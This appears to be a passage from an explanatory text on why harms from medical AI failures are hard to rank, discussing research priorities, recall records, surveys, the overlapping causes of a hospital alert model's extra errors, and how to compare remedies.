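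Risk rankings also depend on which research community produces them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 on AI ethics. The ethics papers focused more on injustice and existing harms, and the safety papers more on risks from future capabilities. Transparency was a shared concern. About 95% of the papers engaged little or not at all with the other field, so a ranking from one group mostly reflects that group's priorities.

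Researchers also choose subjects for reasons unrelated to harm. Anyone with a public set of photographs can test robustness by adding noise and measuring how much worse a model does, but a study of validation mismatch requires access to a working hospital, its records and often a commercial model. A problem can attract few papers because it is hard to study, and a well-studied problem may do less harm because people have learned to manage it.

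Recall records come closer to measuring actual harm, but they include a device only after someone notices a fault and traces it to the device. Staff would easily notice a scanner that shuts down, but they could mistake a sepsis case that the Epic model missed for an ordinary hard case. A misleading explanation is even less likely to lead to a recall, because the harm would probably be attributed to the wrong diagnosis that followed. Recall counts also have to be divided by some measure of use, such as the number of patients each device has assessed. If devices without clinical testing had more recalls, the missing tests might be the reason, but the makers who skipped them might also have been less careful in other ways.

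Surveys of organisations record only the problems that managers know about and are willing to report. A hospital that monitors its models closely may report several problems and so appear to be at greater risk than one that has never checked its models' explanations and reports no problems with them.

Even complete records of harm would not show what share of it each failure caused. When the regional unit opens, the alert model's errors rise from 38 to 110 per 1,000 patients. None of the 72 extra errors would have happened if the mix of patients had stayed the same, or if the model had been as accurate for complex patients as for routine ones. Mismatch and weak robustness therefore each seem responsible for all 72. If plausible explanations delayed a new test by five months, they also contributed to every extra error in those months. The three shares therefore add up to far more than 100%.

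The hospital can compare remedies without first deciding which failure is the largest. It could switch off the alert for complex patients, retrain the model on more of their records, or retest it whenever the mix of patients changes. For each remedy, it can estimate how many of the 72 errors it would prevent and how much staff time it would take.
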